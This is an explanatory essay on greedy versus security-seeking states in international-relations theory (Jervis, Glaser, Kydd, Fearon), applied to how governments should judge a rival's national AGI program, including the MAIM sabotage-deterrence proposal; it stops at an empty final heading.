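# Greedy and Security-Seeking Rivals: Judging the Motives Behind a National AGI Program

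## What separates a greedy rival from a security-seeking one, and why does it matter for AGI?

A government learns from its intelligence services that a rival state may be a year away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Its advisers suggest threatening to disrupt the project unless the rival stops short of AGI. Whether the threat is wise depends a good deal on why the rival wants AGI. If the rival's leaders want it in order to seize territory they have long wanted, a believable threat gives them more to lose by continuing, and they may stop. But if they want AGI because they fear what the other government would do if it got there first, the threat confirms their fear. They might still give in, but they might also hide the work, speed it up or prepare to strike back, which would increase the danger the threat was meant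 to reduce.

In the study of international politics, a *greedy state* wants to expand for reasons other than safety, such as territory, wealth, prestige or ideology. A *security seeker* would expand or arm only to make itself safer, and would be content with the status quo if it felt secure. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have both built theories around this difference. In these theories, the right response to a rival depends on which kind of state the rival is, and a state usually has to respond without knowing. These theories treat a whole country as one rational decision-maker. Glaser concedes in GW Research (2011), a university magazine, that this is inaccurate, but defends it as a simplification that lets one ask what a state in a given position ought to do.

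"Greedy" is a technical term here. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, preferred it to "expansionist" and "aggressor" because those words also cover states that expand out of fear. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the example of Japan before the Second World War, which pushed into China and Southeast Asia partly because no international authority could guarantee its supplies in wartime. A security seeker may even start a war, so its neighbors may need to deter it. Whether a state is greedy depends on its motives, which it knows but its rivals can only estimate. Game theorists call this hidden fact the state's *type*.

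A government can still estimate a rival's motives well. In Glaser's example, the United States worries far more about the prospect of a nuclear-armed Iran than about the arsenal Britain has had for decades. The difference is that American officials are confident they know what Britain wants. Capability and motive are therefore separate questions, and Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), lists them separately among the things that should shape a state's strategy. The same distinction applies to an *AGI program*, a national effort, by a government or by firms it can draw on, to build AGI. Counting a rival's AI chips helps a government judge how soon the program might succeed, but it helps much less in judging what the rival would do with AGI.

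A state can hold both motives at once. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) uses "greedy" for states that may still care about their safety, and his fuller typology includes the insecure greedy state, which a threat can deter and provoke at the same time. Real cases can be even harder to classify. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) discusses the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. At first sight, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent them to protect Cuba and offset American nuclear strength, which is defensive. Later scholarship suggests that he wanted them to put pressure on West Berlin, which is offensive. But he seems to have cared so much about West Berlin because he wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which makes the motive look defensive again. Similarly, a government could want AGI for military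 superiority, and want superiority because it expects an attack, so whether it is labeled greedy or security-seeking depends on how far back one traces its reasons.

### How two states that want only safety can end up as enemies

If every state sought only security and every state knew it, arming would have little point. But states do not know this about each other, and most ways of becoming safer look threatening from outside. Jervis gave the standard account of this *security dilemma*, in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe. A private citizen, he noted, can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states have few measures like that.

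Jervis uses the example of the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon of attack. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was an instrument against Britain. But he added that the Germans knew their trade and colonies were at the mercy of the British fleet whatever Britain intended, which Grey's side tended to forget.

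The problem is worse because intentions can change. Even if a state is sure of its rival's good intentions today, new leaders, values or opportunities could change them later, and no government can bind its successors. AGI looks like a severe case, since a government that starts a program because it fears falling behind may leave its rivals with the same fear.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

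Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) gives two accounts of how states stumble into war. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer by political scientists, describes both as accounts of wars that at least one side hoped to avoid. In both, a policy that leaders chose to keep the peace leads to war.

In the *spiral model*, a threat sets off the escalation. One state arms or issues a warning, expecting better behavior in return. Its rival, which wanted only safety, takes fright and arms as well. The first state's leaders know that they mean no harm and assume that the rival knows it too, so they read its reaction as malice rather than fear. They conclude that their first threat was too mild and make a larger one. Two countries with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way. Under this model, a state should therefore conciliate its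 rival by offering concessions and trying not to frighten it, and should treat threats as the riskier tool.

In the *deterrence model*, a state concedes to a demand from an expansionist rival, hoping to satisfy the rival. The rival concludes that its pressure worked and demands more. Eventually the first state decides that it has conceded enough and issues a warning that it means, but the earlier concessions lead the rival to disbelieve the warning and go too far. Under this model, a state should stand firm from the beginning because concessions are riskier than firmness. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes on Jervis's chapter, counts one misperception in the spiral model and two in the deterrence model, where the first state misjudges the effect of its concession and the rival then misjudges the later warning.

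Glaser noticed that the two kinds of rival also differ in how secure they feel. In the deterrence model, the expansionist rival understands that the state it is pressing has no designs on it, so threats do not make it insecure and firmness does little harm. In the spiral model, the rival lacks this understanding, which is why threats backfire. A leader who chooses deterrence is therefore betting both that the rival is greedy and that it knows it is in no danger.

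Misperception makes spirals easier to start, but they can start without it. In his notes *Three Types of Spirals*, MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that a state may know its measures will frighten a neighbor, expect a hostile reply, and go ahead because it sees no other way to be safe.

The two models give opposite advice, but Jervis (1988) explains in *War and Misperception* that people who argue over them are mostly disagreeing about what a particular rival wants. Testing the models against each other would not settle that disagreement. During the Cold War, American hawks believed that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion and called for military strength, while doves believed that it was largely reacting to American threats and called for restraint. Both could accept Jervis's two models and still disagree about which type of rival the Soviet Union was.

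History has examples of each mistake. At Munich in 1938, British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain conceded the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, to Adolf Hitler, hoping to satisfy him. Hitler took the concession as a sign that Britain would not fight. In 1950, American troops in Korea advanced toward the Yalu River, the Chinese border. Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would enter the war to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did enter the war, American leaders were still sure that they had given it no cause for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

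Jervis warns against relying too heavily on such cases. He thinks the Second World War would have happened even if Britain and France had read Hitler correctly, though it would have started earlier and on better terms for them. An escalating exchange of threats also doesn't prove that the threats caused the conflict. The United States and Japan grew more hostile through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and Pearl Harbor in 1941, mainly because Japan was determined to dominate China and the United States was determined to prevent it, a conflict that better understanding would not have removed.

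Arming whenever in doubt makes sense if the rival is greedy or feels secure, but it can frighten a rival that only seeks security, which is the danger described in the spiral model. Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, left out this danger when he argued for arming while working for Senator Henry Jackson. He said that if the Soviets were aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. Jervis thinks states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it, because leaders who think well of themselves find it hard to see how they could frighten anyone. He also admits that historians study conflicts far more than friendships, so the record is limited evidence of how often leaders judge each other correctly.

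### The sabotage proposal

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to the race for advanced AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focus on superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than AGI. They fear that a state could get from AGI to superintelligence quickly by handing AI research over to AI. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the whole effort moved only ten times faster than today's, it would fit a decade of progress into a year.

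The winner would gain what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that rivals would be subject to the winner's will. The paper expects other powers to prevent this, by force if necessary, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each great power threatens to disable any rival's project that looks like a bid for dominance or risks a loss of human control. The paper focuses mainly on the United States and China. Ordinary commercial AI services are supposed to be off limits, and the paper calls for inspections so that states can tell those services from the projects that worry them.

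Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating actions against a rival's AI project. The first is espionage, followed by covert interference that degrades the project, then open cyberattacks. Next come physical attacks on data centers, which they think would probably be unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. They want each side to know this order in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.

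They offer all this as a description as well as a recommendation. They argue that sabotage is relatively easy and protection is hard. Burying a large data center might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. So any state that seeks a monopoly should already expect its rivals to interfere. When a US congressional commission suggested a "Manhattan Project" for AI, they objected that China would not simply wait for the result.

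The proposal assumes very little about the motives of the state building the AI. Its central argument is that if the rival loses control of a very powerful AI, everyone's survival is in danger, and if it keeps control, it holds a weapon that endangers every other state's survival. Either way, the others have reason to act without knowing what the rival intended. This reasoning is sound for the first branch, because an accident does not depend on the intentions of the people who caused it. It is weaker for the second, because the danger a controlled superintelligence would pose to other states depends partly on what its owner wants. Washington, for example, does not see British nuclear weapons the way it would see Iranian ones. The best defense of setting motives aside is Jervis's point that a state content with its position today may not stay content. A monopoly on superintelligence might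 last long enough for that to matter.

Under this assumption, Hendrycks and colleagues treat the state being deterred much as the deterrence model does, as a would-be monopolist that will hold back if the consequences are severe enough. But elsewhere in the same work, they write that competition between states arises "not from a desire for dominance" but from the need to protect themselves, which is the starting premise of the spiral model. They also expect that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their own AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Officials who reason this way are building AI out of fear, so the deterrence model describes them poorly.

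## How does Glaser match a state's policy to its rival's motives?

Jervis's two models describe a rival that is only afraid and a rival that is only greedy. In his 1992 article, Glaser treated greed and fear as separate questions, so a rival can be greedy, afraid, both or neither. Jervis's models cover only two of these four kinds.

| Kind of rival | Policy that works | Policy that backfires |
|---|---|---|
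| Not greedy, feels secure | Leaving things as they are | A buildup that gives it a reason to worry |
| Not greedy, insecure (spiral model) | Restraint, defensive forces, arms control | Threats and offensive forces |
| Greedy, feels secure (deterrence model) | Firm threats and the strength to carry them out | One-sided concessions |
| Greedy and insecure | Strong defenses that pose little danger to it | Offensive forces, and often one-sided restraint as well |

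A state that is neither greedy nor afraid is hardly a rival, and others need only avoid frightening it. Making a fearful security seeker safer removes its reason to expand, while threatening it strengthens that reason. Drawing on Van Evera, Glaser lists several ways fear makes war more likely. Insecure states become less willing to compromise in political disputes and use more confrontational tactics in a crisis. They also have more reason to launch a *preventive attack*, striking now because they expect the rival to be stronger later.

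A concession cannot reassure a greedy state that already feels secure. It only makes expansion easier, so *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls one-sided concessions to such a state always misguided. In the deterrence model, a state's credibility on one issue also depends heavily on its conduct on others, so backing down on one invites pressure on the rest. Glaser warns against confusing this model with deterrence theory in general, which makes few claims about how expansionist a rival is or how it will interpret a concession. Someone can believe that nuclear weapons deter attacks without believing that any particular rival fits the deterrence model.

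The table is a simplification. Glaser notes that real states fall along a scale from not greedy to extremely greedy, and that fear is hard to measure as a single quantity. A state that sees a small threat to something vital may be as insecure as one that sees a large threat to something minor, yet the two may call for quite different policies.

### The rival that is both greedy and afraid

Glaser thought the insecure greedy state was the most important case that Jervis's models overlooked. In *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), he calls such states "mixed." A mixed state would behave aggressively even if it were certain that its adversary wanted only security, and fear gives it a second reason to do so. The adversary needs a strong deterrent to keep the state from acting on its greed, but a stronger deterrent can make the state more afraid, which can make it harder to deter.

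Some invented numbers make the tradeoff easier to see. Suppose a state values a neighboring province at 40 for its wealth and prestige and, because the state is afraid, at another 20 as a buffer. It has a 50% chance of taking the province, and a war would do it 25 in damage. The expected gain is half of 60, or 30, which is more than the damage, so it attacks.

If the defender builds purely defensive forces that cut the attacker's chance of success to 40%, the attacker's expected gain falls to 24, which is less than the cost of the war, so deterrence works. Offensive forces might cut the chance by the same amount but double the value of the buffer to 40. The expected gain is then 40% of 80, or 32, which leaves the defender worse off than before it armed. Restraint might remove the attacker's fear altogether but leave the defender weaker. It prevents the war if the attacker's chance rises only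 to 60%, where the expected gain is 24, but fails if the chance rises to 70%, where the gain is 28.

So restraint is sometimes right toward a greedy state that feels insecure, but not toward one that feels secure. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* makes this point in general terms and adds that only a detailed model could settle which effect is larger in a given case. Besides knowing whether its rival is greedy, a government would need a rough idea of how much of the rival's aggression comes from fear and how quickly that fear responds to what others do.

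A rival with mixed motives, both greedy and afraid, can look much like a rival whose motives are unclear, and Glaser observes that the two can call for the same policies. Better intelligence helps only with the unclear rival, because a government that knows for certain its rival is both greedy and afraid still faces the whole tradeoff. The two motives can also reinforce each other. A government may justify its expansion as self-defense and come to believe its own justification. Its expansion may also provoke other states to ally against it, and it may then see itself as encircled without recognizing that it caused the alliance.

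Most of this concerns threats meant to keep a rival from starting something. Threats meant to make a rival stop or reverse something, which political scientists call *compellence*, can work differently. A threat to sabotage an AGI program already underway would be an example. Glaser mentions compellence only in a footnote, where he says a state might want to make its rival less secure and then promise to reduce the danger if the rival complies. That bargain depends on the rival believing the promise.

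### How weapons change politics inside the rival

A military policy affects what a rival can do, but it can also change the rival's basic goals and its view of how determined its opponent is. Glaser's 1992 article is mainly about these changes, which he calls *political consequences*. He argues that analysts of military strategy often ignore them and so recommend the wrong forces.

One of Glaser's cases is the American decision to deploy MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let a single missile carry several warheads, each with its own target. American supporters of MIRVs exaggerated Soviet progress on them, according to a history by Raymond Garthoff that Glaser cites, and the Soviets saw the American missiles as an increased threat. Both superpowers deployed MIRVs, ostensibly for greater security. In the Foreign Affairs essay, Glaser writes that American land-based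 missiles became more vulnerable as a result, and that relations worsened, which made the vulnerability seem more dangerous. He thinks both countries would have been safer if neither had deployed MIRVs.

If a state had no other way to protect itself, a rival can learn little about its motives from its offensive forces. If defensive forces would have been enough, the rival has more reason to suspect greed. Even then, Glaser points out, the state may not be greedy. It may have built the weapons to trade them away in arms control talks, or because of domestic politics. A rival needs capable analysts to tell these explanations apart, and some states do this badly. Glaser counts these failures by states as a source of exaggerated fear, separate from the psychological biases of individual leaders.

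The usual explanation of political consequences is that leaders watch what the other side does and change their minds. Glaser offers an alternative in which nobody has to. Most governments contain hard-liners, who expect the worst of the other side and want to compete with it, and moderates, who think cooperation is possible. A threatening policy from abroad gives the hard-liners better arguments and so more influence, while a cooperative policy does the same for the moderates. The state's goals then change because different people are setting them.

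Glaser allows one exception. Moderates can sometimes argue that the foreign threat is a response to their own country's earlier buildup, in which case it counts against the hard-liners. But he doubts they can sustain this argument for long unless the other side soon reciprocates any restraint they secure.

The end of the Cold War is a plausible case of the mechanism encouraging cooperation. Glaser thinks the United States became more cooperative toward Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union partly because the Reagan and Bush administrations learned that cooperation was better, but mostly because American public opinion changed. Even if both administrations had still preferred intense competition, the public would have found their case for it less convincing, and more moderate politicians would have gained. The evidence from Khrushchev's time is more disputed. Some scholars have asked whether American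 policy helped defeat his efforts at disarmament, while the historian William Taubman argues that the United States chose correctly, given how belligerent Khrushchev's own policies were.

This argument complicates Glaser's theory, which usually treats a state's type as fixed. If foreign pressure can change who governs a state, a rival's policy partly determines the motives the rival is trying to estimate. A government that treats a divided rival as greedy may strengthen the people who would make it greedy. But cooperation may not always be best, because hard-liners may already be in control. Just after the Soviet collapse, Glaser wrote that it was difficult to say whether the United States should become more competitive if hard-liners regained power in Russia. He thought competition would probably backfire if Russian institutions were poor at judging foreign threats.

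He also limits the claim to politics. A competitive policy can make the rival more hostile and still be right if its military benefits outweigh that harm. For example, if a rival's misperceptions are so severe that war is unavoidable, the defender should prepare to fight.

### When to compete and when to cooperate

The 1992 article prescribes a policy for each kind of rival. In his later work, Glaser considers a state's whole situation, including what it doesn't know. He began with the view, associated with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that states tend not to cooperate because no higher authority can punish cheating. In *Realists as Optimists* (1995), Glaser accepted that states must look after themselves, but argued that cooperation is sometimes the best way to do so. His example in the Foreign Affairs essay is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States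 and the Soviet Union essentially gave up missile defenses. Each side's defenses would have weakened the other's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so building them would probably have led to a larger arms race and made an attack in a crisis more tempting.

The full theory appeared in *Rational Theory of International Politics* in 2010. There Glaser makes the choice between competition and cooperation depend on three groups of variables:

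- **Motives:** whether the state itself wants only security or is greedy.
- **Material conditions:** how much power it has compared with its rival, whether offense or defense has the advantage, and *distinguishability*, meaning how far outsiders can tell forces meant for defense from forces meant for attack.
- **Information:** what the state knows about its rival's motives, and what the rival knows about the state's own.

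Here, the offense-defense balance compares the cost of an offensive strategy with the cost of a defensive one that provides the same amount of protection.

Changing this balance alone can reverse the advice. Suppose two neighbors of equal wealth both want only security, but neither is sure of the other's motives. Each can spend 100 a year on its forces, both can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and stopping 100 worth of attacking forces takes only 50 worth of defenses. Each state can then protect itself with half its budget, even if its neighbor turns out to be greedy and spends everything on attack. It can leave the rest unspent, and its restraint may also reassure the neighbor, so the theory recommends cooperation.

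Now suppose the same protection costs 200. Neither state can afford enough defense to be safe, and whichever gets ahead can conquer the other. A state that holds back risks being conquered if it has misjudged its neighbor. The theory now tends to favor competition, although both states' motives, wealth and information are the same as before. The two could still try to limit their forces by treaty, and both would gain if it held. But as Glaser notes, such agreements are harder to reach when offense has the advantage, because a little cheating does more damage.

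Distinguishability determines how much a state can show about its motives by choosing defense. When offensive and defensive weapons look alike, a security seeker can't reassure anyone by buying defensive ones. Even when they look different, buying offense doesn't prove greed. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* gives several reasons why a pure security seeker might buy offense: offense may have a great advantage, the state may have promised to defend distant allies, it may need to retake territory lost at the start of a war, or the threat of a counterattack may strengthen deterrence.

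What a state knows about its rival's motives can also change which policy it should choose. Two states that both want only security, and know it, are in a Stag Hunt. Each prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and arms only if it expects the other to arm. If a security-seeking state instead learns that its rival is greedy, it may come to see taking territory as a way to become safer. It then prefers to compete whatever the rival does, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it still wants only security. Some of Glaser's game-theorist colleagues objected that a player's payoffs shouldn't depend on who its opponent is. He agreed that a better version would need a game played over several periods.

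A state also has to consider what its rival knows about it. The Obama administration shifted American forces toward East Asia in response to China's growing military strength. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, Chinese leaders believed the United States already had enough forces there for its stated purposes, so they took the additional ones as a sign of hostility. Kydd has modeled how suspicion can grow this way between rational states.

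Other scholars have questioned whether the balance of offense and defense has the effects Glaser's argument requires. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modeled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States did best when defense had a large advantage, because they needed few arms to deter an attack. As the advantage moved toward offense, they did worse at first and then better again. If this is right, making attack slightly harder could leave states worse off when offense starts with a very large advantage.

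Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost invariably leads them to compete. If he is right, Glaser's conditions for cooperation seldom have much effect on what great powers do. But Glaser's theory is about what a rational state should do, so a long record of competition doesn't refute it. States may have competed when they should have cooperated. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, separated arms buildups that a state's circumstances require from those that fit its circumstances badly, and blamed the second kind for making war unnecessarily likely.

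This defense has a drawback, which Mearsheimer identified in a critique of the 2010 book in the journal *Security Studies*. He argued that the theory is of limited use as a guide to the real world, partly because it is normative rather than explanatory. A state deciding whether to show restraint needs to predict what its rival will do, and a theory of what the rival ought to do is a poor guide if rivals often behave otherwise. In the case of AGI, Glaser's variables are a good list of what a government should find out, but they are weaker grounds for expecting the other government to reason the same way.

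### Russia and China

*Fear Factor* uses Glaser's typology to reinterpret Russia's invasion of Ukraine. One camp traces the war to Vladimir Putin's beliefs about Ukrainian history and to Russian imperial nationalism, and regards Moscow's complaints about NATO as insincere. On this view Russia is greedy and secure, so the West should deter it, build up the ability to coerce it, and press ahead with NATO expansion. Another camp thinks Russia became insecure because NATO expanded eastward, promised Ukraine eventual membership in 2008, and deepened its military ties with Ukraine. Some who blame the West think NATO was greedy, because it wanted to spread democracy and Western influence for reasons unrelated to its members' safety.

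Glaser suggests that Russia may be both greedy and insecure. On this reading, it had ambitions in Ukraine before NATO moved toward including the country, and the prospect of NATO expansion then made it insecure as well. If that is right, the West probably never had a good option. Giving up expansion might have delayed an invasion without preventing it, and admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. NATO instead held out the possibility of membership without granting it, which the Foreign Affairs essay describes as apparently the "worst of both worlds," since it may have frightened Russia without deterring it.

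The mixed reading is plausible, but it is easier to fit to events than either of the other two readings. A greedy and insecure Russia might invade because NATO was too weak or too threatening, so the invasion itself is weak evidence of whether the reading is correct. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as what Russian leaders wanted before NATO began to approach Ukraine.

China is a harder case for the typology. Glaser considers the security dilemma between the United States and China across the Pacific very mild. The ocean makes it virtually impossible for either to invade the other, both are large and roughly equal in power, and both can have nuclear forces that would survive an attack. If only these facts mattered, the two should have little difficulty avoiding an arms competition.

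Taiwan changes this because Chinese leaders consider the island part of their homeland, so they regard preventing its independence as a matter of security rather than expansion. The United States takes no official position on Taiwan's final status but rejects the use of force to settle it. The two governments disagree about what the political status quo is and how anyone may change it, so Glaser says the dispute is not, strictly speaking, a security dilemma. A security dilemma still makes the dispute worse, since even purely defensive weapons on Taiwan could encourage it to declare independence and would reduce China's ability to coerce it. The usual remedy of choosing defense over offense would therefore do little good. Glaser sees only two options for Washington, both bad. It could strengthen its commitment to Taiwan and risk a major war, or end the commitment and perhaps invite an invasion.

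The example exposes a gap in the definition of greed, which works well only when everyone agrees on what counts as expansion. Otherwise, one government may call an action expansion while another calls it defense of its own territory, and more information about what Chinese leaders want wouldn't settle which label is right.

### Would there be any conflict without greedy states?

The political scientist Randall Schweller attacked the whole approach in a 1996 article subtitled *What Security Dilemma?* He argued that greed explains conflict and the security dilemma does not. If every state wants only security, none of them has anything to fear, and there is no conflict to explain. If some state is greedy, its neighbors face a real aggressor and are right to arm against it.

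*The Security Dilemma Revisited* argues that the security dilemma can produce competition even in a world with no greedy states, because no state can be sure that its neighbors aren't greedy. Knowing that a neighbor wants only security may not be enough to prevent competition, because a frightened neighbor might attack to make itself safer. A state therefore also needs to know that its neighbor isn't afraid.

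When a greedy state exists, the security dilemma disappears only if that state also feels secure. An insecure greedy state becomes more aggressive when its neighbors frighten it, so they still have to worry about how they arm. The same reasoning applies to Schweller's reading of history. Proof that Germany wanted war in 1914 would show that the war was no accident, but Glaser points out that discrediting the spiral model would also require showing that Germany's desire for war didn't come from insecurity.

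Schweller is right that the fear Glaser describes is reasonable only if greedy states are common enough, or could appear suddenly enough, to be worth fearing. If no state had ever been greedy and none could become so, security seekers would have little reason to suspect one another. Greed therefore helps explain a conflict even when none of the states in it is greedy. But a government still needs to know which kind of rival it faces before it can choose a policy.

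### Arming when motives are known

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, the political scientist James Fearon (2018) built a model in which costly arming doesn't depend on uncertainty about motives. This raises a different problem for Glaser, whose emphasis on information suggests that states could save a great deal of money by learning each other's motives. In Fearon's model, arms deter attacks, can take territory, and give a state more influence over other disputes. But paying for them makes peace less valuable, so a heavily armed state has less to lose by going to war. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the rival as well.

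Suppose a state has an income of 100 a year and a 60% chance of conquering its rival. Victory would raise its income to 140 and end its need for arms, while defeat would leave it with nothing, so war is worth 84 a year on average. If the state spends 10 on arms, peace is worth 90 and it doesn't attack. If it has to spend 20, peace is worth only 80, so it attacks even though neither side has misjudged the other. The rival can prevent this by arming enough to push the state's chance of winning below about 57%.

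*Arming and Arms Races*, an earlier draft by Fearon (2011), shows how long such a buildup can last. In each period, two identical states decide whether to add a unit of arms and whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender, so a higher *m* favors defense. Both states keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other paused. They stop at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(*m* − 1). Each state builds one unit if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, two at two-to-one, three at 1.5-to-one, and eleven at 1.1-to-one. If an equal force can win, they never stop. In all these cases the states stay at peace but pay for weapons they never use.

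One reply on Glaser's behalf is that these states are greedy, since in Fearon's model each would gain something from conquest, and neither would have a reason to build arms if the gain were zero. But a very small gain is enough. Take a state that receives 10 each period, pays 1 for a unit of arms, and values the next period at 90% of the present one. It meets Fearon's condition for a buildup once conquest would add a little over 1% to its income. By most standards, such a state would count as a security seeker. The model does assume that the side that gets far enough ahead is certain to conquer the other with few losses, and heavier losses would raise the threshold. The model also fits much of Glaser's theory, since in a richer version states build more when they are greedier, when offense has more of an advantage, and when they are worse at noticing a rival's sudden buildup. But it weakens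 the hope that knowing a rival's motives would be enough to end an arms race.

Fearon also considers a security seeker facing a greedy state when each knows the other's motives. The security seeker wants arms to deter an attack, while the greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army it won't be able to use. War is possible but not very likely, and on average the security seeker builds more. In this case, an observer who assumed that the more heavily armed state was the greedy one would usually be wrong.

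## How does Kydd explain suspicion growing between rational states?

When one state builds up its arms, its neighbors often decide it is more aggressive than they had thought. Jervis attributed much of this to leaders' psychological biases. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, modeled governments without these biases and found that a buildup can make even a perfectly rational rival more suspicious. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, say that, to their knowledge, his article is the first formal treatment of a security dilemma in which states lack information about each other.

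### Four types of state

Kydd's model has two states, each either greedy or security-seeking. Before either acts, each receives an intelligence report on the other's motives. The reports are right more often than wrong, and neither state knows what the other's report said. A reassuring report makes a state trusting and an alarming one makes it fearful. There are therefore four types of state, since both greedy and security-seeking states can be trusting or fearful.

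Suppose that 30% of states are greedy and that one report in five is wrong. A state that receives an alarming report should then put the chance that its rival is greedy at about 63%, and a state that receives a reassuring one should put it at about 10%. Two governments can therefore hold very different views of the same rival even if both reason well. Kydd offers intelligence reports as one plausible source of such differences and allows that there are others.

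The game lasts two rounds. In the first, a state can build arms and can also attack. In the second, it can only decide whether to attack, because weapons built that late would be useless in any later war.

Each state is unsure what its rival wants and what its rival believes about it. Kydd's explanation of the spiral depends on the second uncertainty. If a state knew that its rival trusted it, it would take a buildup as proof of greed, since a trusting security seeker has no need of more arms. It would learn nothing from a buildup if it knew that its rival was afraid, since a frightened rival might well arm whatever its motives. Suspicion grows gradually only when the state can't tell whether greed or fear is behind the buildup.

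### What a buildup reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much suspicion should grow. Suppose a state starts with a 0.3 probability that its rival is greedy. Greedy states always build, and half of security seekers build out of fear. Of 100 such rivals, 30 are greedy and build, 35 are security seekers that build, and 35 are security seekers that hold back. Among the 65 that build, 30 are greedy, so a buildup should raise the probability of greed to about 0.46:

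0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

The answer depends heavily on how many security seekers would have built too.

| Share of security seekers that build | Probability of greed after a buildup |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One in ten | 0.81 |
| Half | 0.46 |
| All | 0.30 |

When every security seeker builds up its arms, other states can't learn anything about a state's motives from its buildup. This fits Glaser's point about states that have no other way to protect themselves. Rivals would likewise learn nothing about motives from a national AGI program that any frightened government would have started.

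These numbers also show how the bias Jervis described makes things worse. Leaders who assume that their rival knows they are harmless will see no reason for a security seeker to build out of fear. They therefore treat the buildup as proof of greed, when a reasonable estimate of the probability of greed might be 0.46. Kydd argues that suspicion would have risen from 0.3 even without this mistake.

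But rational inference can't explain why states would overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, as Jervis believed they do. In the example, 65 rivals out of 100 build, which raises the observer's estimate that each is greedy to 0.46. The other 35 hold back, which lowers the estimate to zero, since a greedy state would have built. The average is still 0.3. If governments start with accurate estimates and update them by Bayes' rule, growing suspicion of some rivals has to be balanced by growing trust in others.

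Trust can grow in Kydd's model too. A trusting security seeker reveals its motives by not building arms, so two such states can grow less suspicious of each other under the same conditions that make fearful states more suspicious. A fearful security seeker finds it harder to hold back because it thinks there is a good chance that its rival is greedy and will take advantage. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which an arms race and a war would be costly, are especially likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm, presumably because they have the most to gain from calming a rival. Their restraint still has to carry some risk, since a greedy state would readily copy a gesture with no military importance.

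The same buildup should therefore cause more alarm when it comes from a state that had strong reasons to avoid it. If only one in ten security seekers in that position would build, the observer's estimate of the probability that the state is greedy should rise to 0.81.

### When suspicion leads to war

A more suspicious state doesn't necessarily attack. Kydd notes that his model has to include an advantage to striking first, because otherwise security seekers would be in no danger of war with each other. A state that expected to do just as well by waiting could let its rival move first.

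Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use a simpler game that shows how much suspicion peace can survive. Two states choose at the same moment between a peaceful action and an aggressive one. A normal state gets 1 if both are peaceful and 0 if both are aggressive. If it is aggressive while its rival is peaceful, it gets *g*, which is less than 1, so it would rather have peace. If it is peaceful while its rival is aggressive, it loses *l*. There is also a bad type, which is always aggressive. Peace between normal states is possible only if each puts the probability that the other is bad at no more than

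(1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*)

If *g* and *l* are both 0.6, the limit is 0.4. If the greedy states in the earlier example are the bad type, two security seekers could have stayed at peace when each put the chance that the other was greedy at 0.3, but they can't once both have built and both estimates have risen to 0.46. If surprise is worth less, so that *g* and *l* are both 0.4, the limit rises to 0.6 and peace can survive the buildup. If they are both 0.8, the limit is 0.2, and peace was impossible even before the buildup. Peace is not guaranteed even below the limit, because a state that expects an attack for any reason does better by being aggressive itself.

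Both states have to be under the limit. Suppose everyone knows that one state is normal, but that state strongly suspects its rival. It will be aggressive out of fear, and its rival, foreseeing this, will be aggressive too, despite having no doubts about the first state's motives. The figure of 0.46 therefore probably understates the danger after a buildup, because the observer has also learned that if its rival is a security seeker, it is frightened and may attack as well.

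### The naval race before 1914

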